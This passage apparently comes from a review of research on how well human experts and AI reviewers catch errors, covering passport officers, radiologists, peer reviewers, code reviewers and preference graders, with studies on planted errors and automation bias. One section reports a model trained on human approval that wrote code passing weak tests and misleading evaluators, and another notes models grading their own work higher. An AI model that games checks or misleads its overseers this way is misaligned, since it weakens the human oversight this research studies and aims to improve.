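Passport officers also compare images routinely at work, but this practice has not made them good at it. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested officers in Sydney who averaged more than eight years in the job. In the first test, students came to the officers' desks, and the officers had ten seconds to decide whether a photo on a screen showed the person in front of them. They accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. Real impostors would probably be harder to spot, because the researchers had to choose each false photo from a small and varied group of students, and had taken the photos only days before.

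In the second test, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs, many of them taken years apart. The officers took longer to decide but were not significantly more accurate overall. On a standard test of face matching, 30 officers averaged 79%, while the general population averages 81%.

Years of service did not predict accuracy in any of the three tests. The correlations were −0.24, about zero and −0.11, which show no sign of a benefit, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest one. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports the same result for passport staff who had to find a face among candidates suggested by software. Among the 24 staff who routinely did this work, the correlation was −0.25.

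Some officers in the study by White and colleagues made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%. The photographs must therefore have contained enough information for at least some people to tell the faces apart. Nearly all the officers had taken a short course on comparing faces feature by feature, but it had apparently not helped the weaker ones.

White and colleagues recommend selecting officers by ability, since people who do well on a face-matching test tend to do well when they take it again. Officers who scored higher on the standard test also tended to be better at spotting false photos at their desks (a correlation of 0.43), but their scores did not predict how often they accepted genuine ones.

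### Radiologists who read more mammograms

The evidence from mammography is mixed because experience relates differently to misses than to false alarms. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* reports on 28 radiologists who read the same 200 mammograms, about 30 of which showed cancer.

| Group | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | d′ (derived) |
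|---|---|---|---|
| 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms | 85% | 34% | 1.45 |
| 7 radiologists who did not | 84% | 44% | 1.15 |

The routine readers were better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, not just more reluctant to report cancer, and their whole advantage was that they raised fewer false alarms. Readers within each group differed much more than the two groups did. In both groups, the weakest reader found 63% of the cancers and the best found 97%, though with only about 30 cancers, some of that spread is chance.

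A larger study examined 783,965 mammograms read by 120 American radiologists in everyday practice. Its lead author, Diana Buist, told Diagnostic Imaging that, contrary to expectations, the team saw "no clear association between volume and sensitivity" (the share of cancers detected). Radiologists who read more mammograms each year did have fewer false alarms. Sensitivity was lower among radiologists who mostly read screening mammograms than among those who read a larger share of diagnostic ones, which doctors order to investigate a symptom or a suspicious finding.

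Comparisons between countries fit the result for reading volume. According to the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2011), Europe and Canada require radiologists to read 5 to 10 times as many mammograms as the United States does, and their screening programmes have fewer false alarms while finding cancer at a similar rate. Buist recommended raising the American minimum to 1,000 or 1,500 screening mammograms a year and adding a minimum for diagnostic mammograms.

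This recommendation assumes that reading more mammograms makes radiologists better. The studies show only that the two are correlated. Clinics may give more mammograms to radiologists who already raise few false alarms, and countries' screening programmes differ in many ways besides how much each radiologist reads. A trial that assigned radiologists to different workloads would provide much stronger evidence.

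### Regular patterns and prompt feedback

One explanation for these differences comes from two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied the skill of firefighters and other professionals. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe skilled intuition as recognition: something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory. They conclude that people can acquire this skill only under two conditions:

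- The environment must be regular enough, with stable relationships between cues that someone could in principle identify and what later happens.
- People must be able to learn those relationships, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but better decisions win more often over time. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first condition, regularity, and experienced experts have done no better at it than ordinary newspaper readers. Intensive care for newborn babies meets both conditions, and some nurses who work there can recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test does. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise argue that experience produces expertise only when the task is predictable and feedback is immediate and accurate.

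Face matching seems to meet the first condition but not the second. Some officers scored 100%, so the cues were there to be learned. But White and colleagues note that officers rarely find out whether their decisions were right. An officer who lets an impostor through will probably never hear about it.

When reading mammograms, radiologists can learn about their false alarms sooner than their missed cancers. A woman with a suspicious mammogram has further tests, so the radiologist can soon learn that it was a false alarm. A missed cancer may not appear for a year or more, and another doctor may find it. This would explain why radiologists who read more mammograms have fewer false alarms but miss as many cancers. It might also explain the benefit of diagnostic work, if radiologists who investigate suspicious findings are more likely to learn what those findings turned out to be.

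Fingerprint examiners are a harder case for the theory. Ridge patterns are highly regular, but in real casework nobody knows for certain who left a print. Trainees can get reliable feedback because instructors can give them prints from known sources. Accuracy stops rising after a few years, perhaps because that feedback stops, or perhaps because examiners have learned most of what there is to learn by then.

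Fingerprint examiners get especially little feedback on the true matches they reject. Standard guidelines require a second examiner to check every declared match, but checks on rejections are optional and many organisations skip them. In Ulery and colleagues' 2011 study, 65% of examiners said they knew of no match they had wrongly rejected since their training, although most of them must have wrongly rejected at least one in the test itself. The researchers estimated that a second examiner who did not know the first decision would have cut wrong rejections from 5.3% of true matches to 0.85%.

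Feedback may help explain why examiners reject true matches much more often than they declare false ones, but so may caution. Their profession regards a false match as the more serious error, because it could help to convict an innocent person, so they set a high threshold for declaring a match. The new trainees became this cautious before they became any more accurate.

The main weakness of the theory is that once we know a group of experts performs well, we can usually find something in their work that counts as good feedback. A fair test would vary the feedback given to people who do the same job. White and colleagues cite experiments in which feedback improved face matching, but only modestly, so giving feedback to passport officers would probably not make them as good at their task as fingerprint examiners are at theirs.

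### Why years of grading may teach little

Whether graders of AI outputs meet the first condition depends on what they judge. A false step in a proof is wrong for reasons that another mathematician could point to. Kahneman and Klein say it is nearly impossible to predict whether a share will rise, so experience would not teach a grader to judge the share recommendations in an AI-written investment report, though it could teach them to check the arithmetic.

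The second condition is a bigger problem. Graders who approve a legal brief with an invented precedent will rarely find out that they made a mistake. A company could tell them how often they agree with other graders. That feedback is prompt and clear, but it rewards agreement, so if most graders overlook the same error, a grader who catches it gets a worse score.

Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments that teach people the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. Training a model on a grader's approvals might also make the grader's judgement seem better than it is, because the grader then sees more answers that look right.

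Graders also work with material that keeps changing. Kahneman and Klein discuss a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among chess masters, accountants and livestock judges, among others, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges and college admissions officers. Experts tended to do better when the things they judged stayed the same. Fingerprints stay the same, but AI companies release new models every few months. A grader who has learned that one model invents citations may keep looking for invented citations when the next model makes subtler mistakes.

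Knowledge of the subject should stay useful longer than familiarity with one model's errors, since a false step in a proof is false whichever model wrote it. Ten years as a tax lawyer probably prepare someone better to find errors in a new model's tax advice than two years of grading an earlier model's. This is an inference from other professions, and testing it would require following the same graders from one model to the next.

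Even real experts are often good at only part of their job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. In their example, auditors may judge accounts receivable well but be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, a lawyer who writes excellent briefs may be poor at finding the flaw in someone else's. Years of reading medical images also did little to stop people from missing a second abnormality.

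The fingerprint studies offer some encouragement, because examiners had their greatest advantage over novices on lookalikes, and a good model's wrong answers may also closely resemble right ones. A company could have graders practise on pairs of nearly identical answers, one of which contains a known error, and tell them immediately whether they chose correctly. But the results for new fingerprint trainees suggest that a few weeks of this might make graders more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors.

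### Claimed expertise and tested expertise

Recruiters who cannot measure skill often rely on what applicants say about themselves. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared people who claimed relevant expertise with people who did not. Participants read Reddit comments containing a form of "they" and decided whether it meant several people, one specific person, or nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt"). Hartmann used Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online studies, to hire 41 native English speakers who had listed "English language" as an area of expertise and 25 who had not. The third group was seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes and spoke English as a second language.

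| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed expertise in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Claimed no such expertise | 25 | 69.0% |
| Recruited for good results in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

Claiming expertise in linguistics made no difference. Hartmann suggests that Prolific's category was too vague, and some people may have ticked it without having studied the subject. The result is therefore weak evidence about the value of real linguistic training, but it shows that a label on a recruitment site can be useless for finding people who have it.

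The local students' lead is less certain. There were only seven of them, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped them with this pronoun. Participants were also labeling sentences rather than looking for errors in a model's work.

Hartmann also selected people by performance. He removed those who scored below chance on comments that could be understood only by looking up the original discussion, then kept the more accurate half of the remaining experts. This left 20 people with an average accuracy of 78.5%. That figure probably exaggerates the benefit of testing people, because he used the same answers to choose them and to score them, and some of those chosen will have been lucky. A company should choose graders on one set of items and measure their accuracy on another.

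The selection may also have excluded capable people. Only two of the seven local students were kept, even though the seven averaged higher than the 20 people selected. Each person saw only four comments that required looking up the discussion, so one or two mistakes could have excluded someone.

The best AI model in the study, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%. Only one of the 73 people did better, one of the local students, who scored 95.7%. A recruiter looking for native speakers with self-declared expertise would have missed that student.

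## Tests with planted or known errors in manuscripts, code and model answers

Researchers who test how well people find errors in manuscripts, computer code and model answers often plant the errors themselves, so they know where each one is. In two large tests of this kind, medical journal reviewers missed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the serious errors.

### What planted errors can measure

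Planted errors may differ from natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared reviewers of model-written Python code on two sets of bugs. One set contained genuine bugs that graders had already caught during ordinary work for OpenAI, and these were relatively easy for people to spot. For the other set, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs. The inserted bugs were harder to spot and more serious on average, but McAleese and colleagues warn that they differed considerably from the mistakes models make on their own.

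Planted errors probably contradict the text around them more often than a model's own mistakes do. If a researcher changes a number in a paper's abstract, the results section still contains the right one, and a careful reader can spot the mismatch without knowing the subject. But a model that gets a tax rule wrong may apply the same wrong rule throughout its answer. Tests with planted errors could therefore overestimate how well graders would catch a capable model's mistakes. They could also underestimate it if the testers deliberately choose errors that are hard to find, as OpenAI's contractors did.

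Another difficulty is that the original text is rarely free of errors. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built an automatic checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries. The researchers examined 316 of these flags and confirmed 83%. A study that scores only planted errors gives a reviewer no credit for reporting such a mistake and might count the report as a false alarm.

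Planted errors can help to estimate how many natural ones remain. Bianchi and colleagues also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. The number of real mistakes in a typical published paper is then roughly

flags per paper × share of flags that are real ÷ sensitivity

or 4.7 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60, which is about 6.5. This assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. The 83% also comes only from papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially serious, so the estimate is crude. Most of the mistakes were minor, but all of these papers had passed peer review.

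### Peer reviewers of medical papers

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports measurably changed how many weaknesses they found. One group did not know they were in a study, and results did not differ significantly between the groups, so the low scores don't seem to come from people taking a test less seriously than real work.

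A larger trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal, gave similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed 71%, 70% and 67%.

Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Some of these misses may be harmless, because reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper, but that would not explain the errors missed by reviewers who did not reject it. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with less than 40% of the others. Someone who recommends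 publishing a trial has no reason to keep quiet about such a flaw, so most of the others had presumably missed it or thought it unimportant.

Satisfaction of search may also have lowered the scores, since each paper contained 14 errors.

Most of the BMJ reviewers still reached the right verdict. On the second paper, 76% of those without training recommended rejection, although they found only 2.1 of the nine major errors on average. A paper with many serious faults is easy to reject because a reviewer needs to notice only one or two. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one of nine is about 95%. For a model answer with only one serious error, the chance is 29%. Graders could therefore do well on poor answers and badly on nearly perfect ones, even if they were equally likely to spot each error in both.

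Reviewers differed more than chance would explain. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors caught per reviewer for the first BMJ paper. If every reviewer had been equally likely to catch any given error, and each catch had been independent, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 1.4. Some reviewers were evidently more skilled, more thorough or more willing to criticise than others.

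These studies mainly measured how many planted errors reviewers found, so a reviewer who criticised everything would have scored well, which makes the effect of training hard to interpret. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to a day of face-to-face training or a self-taught package. In the second paper they reviewed, trained reviewers found about three of the nine major errors, compared with 2.1 for untrained reviewers. The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. They may have become better at spotting errors, or just more critical, as new fingerprint trainees do. Their advantage had disappeared about six months after the training.

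Later reviews of the evidence are no more encouraging about training reviewers. Cochrane, which reviews medical research, summarised ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, although the trials disagreed and the estimate was imprecise. In some of these trials, the training consisted of showing reviewers the editor's rating of their report, which may not have identified the errors they missed.

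*Peer Review* describes a 2007 study in which Callaham and Tercier found that no identifiable type of formal training or experience predicted how well reviewers performed. They recommended that journals routinely rate reviews to identify good reviewers.

Reviewers also miss errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of real randomised trials, slightly worse than the 25–33% in the two experiments. The figures are only loosely comparable, because a reporting deficiency is not the same as an error of method, but they don't suggest that planted errors made reviewers look worse than they are.

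A journal normally uses more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of catching a given error, at least one would catch it 64% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to catch tends to be hard for the others.

### People who review model-written code

McAleese and colleagues tested contractors from the same pool as the people who graded ChatGPT's answers. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. The researchers also collected critiques of the same programs from an ordinary version of ChatGPT and from CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that they had trained to find faults. Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors.

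OpenAI had asked the people inserting the bugs to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, so the test favoured bugs that models tend to miss. CriticGPT did have an advantage, because its training included many bugs that people had inserted in the same way, but that cannot explain why ordinary ChatGPT did better than the contractors.

Part of the models' lead probably came from a lower threshold for reporting problems. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more comments were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors commented less and raised far fewer false or trivial points. The study therefore shows that the models missed fewer bugs, but it does not show how much better they were at telling faulty code from sound code.

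McAleese and colleagues read some of the contractors' reviews to see why they had missed so much. They attributed the misses mainly to the reviews being too short, then to lack of knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. If this ranking is right, hiring programmers with more specialised knowledge would have solved only part of the problem. However, the researchers did not test it by asking contractors to write longer reviews.

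Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone and made fewer false complaints than the model. Other reviewers preferred the edited critiques to unaided ones more than 60% of the time, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT*.

The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When the model reported a problem, another person saw the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the model had already reported a problem. Some people may also have accepted a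 criticism they could not check. Even so, the result suggests that second reviewers without a critique missed many of the same flaws.

These experiments used short, single-file programs. Coding agents can now change many files at once, which creates more places where a reviewer could miss an error.

In the programming half of their 2024 study, Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval makes its code harder to judge. This half did not use the truncated stories that weakened the study's reading-comprehension results. Ten university students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. They misjudged 31.3% of programs from the original model and 45.7% of those from the trained model. They approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although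 those programs were hardly any more likely to be correct.

The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people check for. Faulty programs could also pass every test a student wrote, probably because training had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate their evaluators, who mostly wrote simple tests. It correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

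The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model trains against a check with known gaps and people whose own checks have the same gaps then judge the results. It is weaker evidence about developers who use thorough tests. The problems came with an average of 34 tests each, and a model that had to pass all of them would have had less chance to produce programs that only looked correct.

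### Experts who look for errors in model answers

Later studies extended these comparisons to doctors, lawyers and other specialists, and tested whether they could say what was wrong with an answer. In *FindTheFlaws*, the collection of annotated answers described earlier, Recchia and colleagues compared human experts with models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the share of flawed items for which the expert and the best model each identified the same error as the reference standard.

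| Material | Who set the human score | Human score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to difficult medical exam questions | One clinician | 34% | 80% |
| Sentences about surgery | Majority vote of three clinicians | 85% | 82% |
| Sentences about US contract and evidence law | Human experts | 59% | 82% |
| Sentences about Lojban, a constructed language | One expert | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | Programmers | 60% | 77% |
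| Arguments with the right verdict on a program but faulty reasons | Programmers | 26% | 40% |

The medical exam answers are particularly useful because a model made all the errors while trying to answer the questions, rather than researchers planting them. The clinician identified the actual error in only about a third of the 160 flawed answers, while OpenAI's o3 did so in four-fifths. But one clinician's results are weak evidence about doctors in general, and the researchers deliberately selected difficult questions. They note that several clinicians together might have done better.

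The surgery results are only weak evidence that groups do better. The combined vote of three clinicians matched the best model, but the two tests used different questions and different tasks. In the surgery test, people judged one sentence at a time, so they could not overlook the faulty passage entirely. The human score also rests on only 39 flawed sentences.

The last row of the table shows the hardest case for both people and models. Each argument reached the right conclusion about whether a program worked but gave a wrong reason. The programmers matched the reference explanation only 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues found that both people and models often missed subtle flaws in arguments with correct conclusions. Some of the low score may reflect disagreement about which flaw mattered most. Still, a grader who knows the final answer is correct may read the reasoning less critically,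 and a company that trains a model on that grader's scores could reward bad reasoning.

Experts may not look for every kind of error, even in a subject they know deeply. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had ten scientists judge a model's answers to questions about their own papers. The scientists readily noticed wrong and incomplete answers, but they seemed to overlook some subtle fabrications and citation errors until the researchers gave them a list of 20 error patterns. The study was small and qualitative, and a second look at the answers might have helped as much as the list did.

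Their knowledge did help them describe what was wrong. In an earlier phase of the project, a model's answer about how a microphone array was tested left out the main first test. The model's developer noted only that the answer lacked crucial detail, while the scientist recognised that it had the sequence of tests wrong.

Other evaluators may rely on how an answer reads. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written but wrong answers. Both the tasks and the scoring forms changed between rounds, so the study can't separate the effect of density from that of the form or of fatigue.

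### Graders who do not notice a swapped choice

A person can miss an error because they lack the knowledge to recognise it or because they aren't paying close attention. Most of the tests above don't separate these two causes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran an experiment that required almost no specialist knowledge. Fifty people recruited through Prolific compared pairs of AI responses and chose the better one, much as graders do for RLHF. The next page normally showed the response they had chosen, and participants had to explain their choice. In four trials per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, without telling them.

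Participants failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). Psychologists call this choice blindness. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people failed to notice 87% of swaps at the time. Some of Wu's participants wrote detailed reasons for preferring the response they had just rejected. One had chosen a response that explained Lucifer's name "morning star" by connecting it with Venus. After the swap, this person praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

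People don't need to know a subject to notice that a text is not the one they picked a moment ago, so most of the failures must have come from inattention, poor memory or reluctance to object. But the experiment did not test whether people who know more about the subject would notice more swaps. They might, since someone with a firm reason for preferring a response should remember it better.

The figure of 91% also exaggerates how many people were fooled. Thirty-nine participants reported none of their four swaps, while the other 11 caught 18 of their 44. Nine of the 39 described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so they may have noticed it and said nothing. Some participants who reported no swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests they had some memory of it. The page did not show the two responses side by side, and many people may not have cared much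 which was better. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time.

Wu argues that unnoticed swaps would corrupt the data for RLHF, but the experiment does not imply that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because nobody swaps graders' choices in ordinary grading. The written justifications that participants gave for swapped responses were indistinguishable in length and timing from genuine ones. When a company asks graders to explain their scores, then, a fluent explanation does not prove that they examined the answer carefully.

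Wu also reversed some of the labels used to train two reward models. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a quality check could easily miss. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences left the reward signal largely intact, while reversing them on the 30% with the closest preferences nearly destroyed it. Graders are also most likely to choose carelessly when the comparison is close, so their mistakes could do more damage than the same number of random ones.

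### AI reviewers on planted errors

AI models now do the same kind of checking. In a test by Bianchi and colleagues, the GPT-5 checker caught 67% of the planted mistakes in mathematics, 62% of those in tables and figures, 56% of those in ordinary text and 54% of the wrong cross-references. With only 90 planted mistakes in total, these differences could be due to chance.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a larger test with 15 astrophysics papers from April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers from July. They planted 357 errors of four types and three degrees of severity, spread over three copies of each paper so that no copy had more than four errors. For example, a subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign in a minor term, and a blatant numerical error might be percentages that added up to more than 100%. Twelve AI systems reviewed the papers,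 and the table shows results for five of them, with separate results by error type for astrophysics.

| AI reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All, astrophysics | All, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical (several models with checking tools) | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% | 73% |
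| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence instruction | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instruction | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% | 11% |

The more severe an error was, the more often the capable systems detected it. The strongest systems still found 57–73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones. Two small open models designed for reviewing papers or finding errors in them did worst, finding less than 3% of the errors. One had been trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, but this apparently did not teach it to find errors.

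No people reviewed these papers, so the results do not show whether AI reviewers are better than human ones. The one-sentence instruction was to write a journal referee's report, which is close to what journals ask of people. With this instruction, models found between 12% and 61% of the errors in astrophysics papers, compared with the 29–33% of major errors that the BMJ reviewers found. But Schroter and colleagues planted errors in the design and conduct of medical research, while Zubeldia and colleagues used errors with a precise location in the text, which may be easier to find.

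Models, too, can miss errors that they could have found with more checking. Zubeldia and colleagues asked Claude Code, a coding agent, to review astrophysics papers under two sets of instructions. It could run programs and download papers in both cases. When simply asked for a referee's report, it read the papers, wrote its reports without running any checks, and found 29% of the errors. When given detailed instructions on what to verify, it wrote programs to check the numbers and found 61%.

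Even then, the agent never downloaded the cited papers, though it could have. Skepthical must retrieve them, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for Claude Code. On machine-learning papers, required retrieval gave Skepthical no advantage. The other models seem to have recognised many false citations in that field from memory, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. Requiring graders to open the sources might likewise help most when they work outside the literature they know, though nobody has tested that with this design.

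Zubeldia and colleagues found that, for most systems, less than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers were clearly wrong. This share is different from the false alarm rate. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A person who relied on such a system would therefore need to know enough mathematics to reject the false ones.

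AI models also did most of the scoring in this test, and the researchers checked the detection scores against a human judge for only one paper. This calls for some caution because in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), which used newer models, a model typically scored its own project about 9 percentage points higher than other models did. Zubeldia and colleagues reduced this risk by having models from three companies vote on whether a review had found each error.

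AI reviewers may also miss the same errors as one another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of real papers submitted to *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms overlapped by 21% between two AI reviewers and by 3% between two human reviewers. Editors often choose reviewers with different expertise, which may explain some of the difference. Each AI reviewer was also limited to five points, so they may all have chosen the most obvious ones. If the overlap reflects shared blind spots, a second AI reviewer will catch fewer of the first one's misses than its overall detection rate suggests.

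## Experiments in which professionals check a machine's judgement

AI reviewers sometimes flag errors that aren't there, so someone has to decide which of their verdicts to accept. That person can accept a wrong judgement they would have rejected unaided, which is called automation bias, or override a judgement that was right. Researchers have found both failures, sometimes in the same people.

Automation bias is hard to measure because it depends on what the person would have decided alone. A doctor who agrees with a machine's wrong judgement might have made the same mistake without it.

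### Teachers who correct a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) avoided this problem by giving everyone the same wrong mark and changing only its supposed source. The researchers showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, already marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the mark should have been 8 and was too harsh. The others saw only one, so it should have been 2 and was too lenient. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of teachers that the mark came from a colleague and the rest that it came from an AI system, then asked them all for their own mark.

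Thanks to the list, teachers needed only simple arithmetic to find the error. A teacher who kept the mark of 5 would be off by 3 points.

| Suggested mark | Average remaining error, colleague's mark | Average remaining error, AI's mark | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (not significant) |

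When the mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label. This is a difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' age, experience and other characteristics. Without the adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

The label made no significant difference when the mark was too lenient. The confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when the researchers analysed both groups together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

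The teachers left much of the error uncorrected whichever label they saw. Some may have done so on purpose, since several commented that marks should take account of illness or learning difficulties. They also had little incentive to correct it, as the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the error came from seeing one at all.

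The effect of the label did not vary significantly with teaching experience, which averaged about 20 years. It appeared larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues urge caution about these comparisons because some of the confidence intervals overlap, so the results are weak grounds for rejecting graders who are younger or confident with technology.

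The researchers think that teachers accepted harsh marks from the AI because they saw it as competent and responsible, but the evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the source of the mark only after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they deferred to its ability.

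### Wrong suggestions in medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
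|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions from the AI lowered radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience. The most experienced radiologists were misled least, but they still misrated more than half of the mammograms shown with a wrong suggestion.

These figures probably overstate the harm in ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, notes that the researchers simulated the AI, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a real product. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers also did not test the radiologists without suggestions. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate even without them.

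Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, describe a newer experiment with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read a set of mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. For the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

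The AI's false marks did no such harm. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. Both changes could be explained if readers using the AI needed stronger evidence to recall a patient, perhaps because they took the absence of a mark as a sign that an area was healthy. All of them read the cases without the AI first, so the order may also have contributed.

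The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI had not marked, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and their fixations were slightly shorter with the AI. These differences seem too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity, unless readers were looking in different places, which is possible. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. They detected cancer more accurately overall, but this way of searching would be risky when the AI has marked the wrong place or nothing at all.

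Experience may protect people from a machine's false alarms better than from its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable when they worked alone but only 23% when they saw the AI's marks. Moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, but the pattern resembles one in mammography, where radiologists who read many mammograms raise fewer false alarms than others but miss about as many cancers.

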